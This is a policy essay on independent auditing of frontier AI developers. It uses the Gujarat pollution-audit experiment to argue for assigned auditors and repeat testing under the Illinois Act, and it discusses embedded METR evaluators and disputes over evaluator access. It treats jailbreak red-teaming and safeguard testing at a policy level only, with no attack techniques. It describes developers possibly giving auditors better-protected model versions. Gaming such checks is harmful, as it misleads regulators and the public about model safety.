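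The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The Act does not specify how much effort testers must put into attacking a model. Suppose one developer promises 480 hours of adaptive attacks before each release and delivers 300, while another promises "appropriate testing" and delivers 40. The auditor would probably report a deviation by the first developer and might find none by the second. Developers therefore have a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that most of them already used vague wording for major decisions. The Act discourages this only slightly, by requiring a developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days.

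A compliance audit can still be useful. The auditor could compare the published number of testing hours with the testers' own logs, check that they tested the version now on sale, and find out whether bad results reached the people who approved the release. Readers of the published reports can't do any of this. But if a developer promises only a fixed test in its framework, it can pass the audit with a model that the first adaptive attacker will break.

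### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat has required outside pollution audits since 1996. Plants that might pollute heavily must hire and pay an auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. The written rules were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor whose reports were inaccurate.

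Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the system was still largely corrupt. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements.

The team worked with the regulator to run a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They left 240 plants under the old rules and chose 233 at random for new ones. Under the new rules, each plant got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.

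In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500. Late that year, the colleges also measured a sample of plants audited under the old rules, where the auditors had no reason to expect a check.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles from boilers, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just under the limit, where a plant passes without attracting attention.

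| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

The new rules thus cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. This is strong evidence that the incentives changed the reports, because these auditors' reports would have shown no such difference if the experiment had merely attracted more honest firms.

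Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the overall difference, which shrank to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings.

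The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. At plants that discharged their wastewater without further treatment, one measure of organic waste averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. Its standard deviation was 203, so a fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 61 milligrams. That is a large improvement, but it would still leave the average plant far above the limit. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator punished them hardest. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

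Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped when they began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the team didn't randomise that step. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors had it run longer. About 30% of plants filed no report in a given year under either set of rules. The team tentatively estimates that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but the benefit figure rests mostly on uncertain assumptions about the harm pollution does.

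### Which features suit AI

Assignment and repeat testing could both carry over, and a simple calculation shows why they belong together. Let V be the future profit that an auditor expects to lose by reporting honestly, s the probability that a second tester exposes a false report, and L what the auditor loses if that happens. Leaving aside the cost of doing the work, honesty pays when

s × L ≥ V.

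Suppose an AI auditor makes $500,000 a year in profit from a developer and hopes to keep it as a client for six more years, but a critical report would carry a 50% chance of losing it. Then V is 0.5 × 6 × $500,000 = $1.5 million. If s is 0.2, L has to be at least $7.5 million, or 15 years' profit from that client. If a regulator assigns the auditor, the developer can't drop it and V falls to nearly zero. But if nobody repeats the tests, s is also close to zero, and the auditor can collect the fee without doing the work.

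V may be especially large in AI because there are so few clients. A Gujarat audit team could take on up to 15 plants, whereas an AI auditor might have only two or three developers and depend heavily on each. AI also has few auditors to assign, while Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Even METR explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had never meant to claim it had audited anything. Money may now bring more people into the field. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, seven times CAISI's appropriation for the year.

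An auditor needs time to learn how a developer's systems work, so randomly assigning a new auditor every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated clients. A single, non-renewable three-year term would keep most of the benefit of random assignment, because the auditor would gain nothing by pleasing the developer near the end.

The measurement is the hardest part to copy. Two laboratories that sample the same waste water by the same method should get similar results, but two honest red teams testing the same model may get different ones. Suppose two equally good teams independently search for a jailbreak, and each has a 50% chance of missing it. In 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases, the first team will miss it and the second will find it. A regulator that punished an auditor for one such miss would often be punishing bad luck. The regulator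 would need many audits to recognise a careless auditor, and with so few developers, those might take years to accumulate.

Paying AI auditors for agreeing with a second team, as in Gujarat, could also do harm. An auditor would do best by running the standard attacks the second team will probably run, and would lose money by finding a jailbreak that nobody else finds. It seems better to pay a bonus for each serious weakness that a second team can reproduce, and to reserve penalties for false records or missing work. The second team can check for those fairly precisely by rerunning stored attacks, rescoring a random set of transcripts and comparing the hours claimed with the logs. With only about ten developers, it should repeat a fifth of the tests in every audit, because repeating a fifth of the audits would reach each developer only once in five years.

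A test is easier to repeat on an AI model than on an industrial plant, because a plant's emissions change from day to day, while a developer can keep an exact copy of the model and filters that the first team tested. The repeat test should use that copy. It should also use ordinary customer accounts, because a developer could give its auditor a better-protected version than its customers get. Plants in Gujarat had a similar opportunity, since auditors announced their visits and a plant could run its cleaning equipment just for the day.

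The Gujarat plants cleaned up because the regulator could shut them down. In Illinois, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on computation and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. A damaging public report might cost a developer much more than the fine, but the developer redacts the report before publication.

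### Four ways to choose the tester

Governments can also do the testing themselves, as UK AISI and CAISI do. If they leave it to others, they have roughly four options.

| Tester | Access | Skill | Independence | Ability to re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | High | None | Any time, if it wants to |
| An evaluator the developer hires | Set by contract | Varies, and a developer may prefer a lenient one | Weak if it hopes for more work | Needs the developer's consent |
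| An assigned auditor paid from a levy | Set by law | Limited by the supply of auditors | Strong | Strong if the law requires repeat tests |
| Evaluators inside the developer | Close to an employee's | High, and improves as they learn the systems | Depends on who chooses, pays and can remove them | Continuous while they stay |

Developers will always do most of the testing, because they have the model first and know it best. Their results are useful for finding faults, but a government shouldn't rely on them alone when a bad result would delay a profitable release.

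An outside auditor adds a second opinion and can learn a good deal if the developer cooperates. When METR reviewed a 2025 risk report, Anthropic gave it unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The Illinois Act gives auditors a right to materials but doesn't mention interviews. The weak point is who pays the auditor. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it but says that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

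An assigned auditor paid from a levy comes closest to the Gujarat reform, and the cost looks modest. If a technical employee costs $350,000 a year, as IFP assumes, a team of six costs $2.1 million. Adding 20% for repeat tests brings the total to about $2.5 million per developer before computing costs, or 0.5% of revenue for the smallest company the Illinois Act covers. From January 2027, Illinois will charge large developers a yearly fee. An earlier text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* set this fee at each developer's share of the cost of administering the law. The legislature could add the cost of the auditors to the fee. A government body, or one of the research centres proposed as assessors for the classified US benchmark, could do the repeat tests.

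The assigned auditor would still need good access, and embedded evaluators now have the best access. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access like an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can demand the removal of some sensitive findings.

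The first results show how much that exception matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping rival developers. METR had the right to disclose the existence of redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which is more candid than redacting silently. Readers still have to take METR's word for much of the reasoning, and a rival evaluator can't check it. A government official cleared to read the full version could check it, which is a good reason to give the state more than the redacted copy Illinois provides for.

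In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison makes the present arrangement look better than it is, because a bank supervisor works for the regulator and the bank can't remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. An assigned team with a legal right to stay would combine METR's access with the independence of the Gujarat auditors, though years in the same office could still make its members reluctant to embarrass the people they work beside.

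### Whether staff can talk to evaluators

An evaluator inside a company depends on employees who are willing to explain what the documents leave out, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how difficult this can become. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

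The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company needs confidentiality rules even for staff who work with evaluators, and breaking those rules could justify a dismissal. But employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less, whatever the reason for these three dismissals. A law could reduce the uncertainty by stating what staff may tell an auditor and protecting them when they do. The earlier text of the Illinois bill protected safety staff who reported serious dangers or violations to the state, to federal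 authorities or to certain people within the company, but it didn't list the auditor.

### Proposals for stronger audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a much broader audit than the one in Illinois. Independent experts would assess the whole organisation, with deep and secure access, and update their conclusions as risks change. The paper also proposes several levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a light review from a thorough one, and considers alternatives to payment by the audited company. These levels would work well for adaptive adversaries if each one specified an attack budget. A certificate could then show, for example, that the safeguards had withstood a criminal group for 480 hours, without implying anything about how they would fare against a government's attack.

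Anthropic has moved towards similar ideas. Its June 2026 proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator and would let the government block dangerous releases. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the proposal includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop developers from choosing a lenient one. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast companies use AI to build better AI, and slowing the advance of the frontier.

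David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. The charge has some merit, because Anthropic is a market leader and a speed limit could protect its lead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) also points to Anthropic's commercial position and its preparations to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

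The charge is weaker against the audits than against the speed limits. Anthropic's June proposal covers only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, so a small rival would pay nothing for audits. Assigning evaluators would also take away Anthropic's freedom to choose its own. The present system, in which a developer picks and pays its evaluator and edits what the evaluator publishes, offers far more opportunity for capture.

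These proposals all depend on institutions that barely exist. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of an OpenAI framework, observes that the framework specifies federal preemption of state law in far more detail than the measurement methods and assessors it relies on. Illinois has a little time to build these institutions. The first audits are due in 2028, and the emergency management agency must send the legislature its first report, with any recommended changes to the Act, by 1 January 2029. If the state had a second team repeat part of each audit in 2028, the agency would know by the time it reports how far it could trust auditors the developers had chosen.
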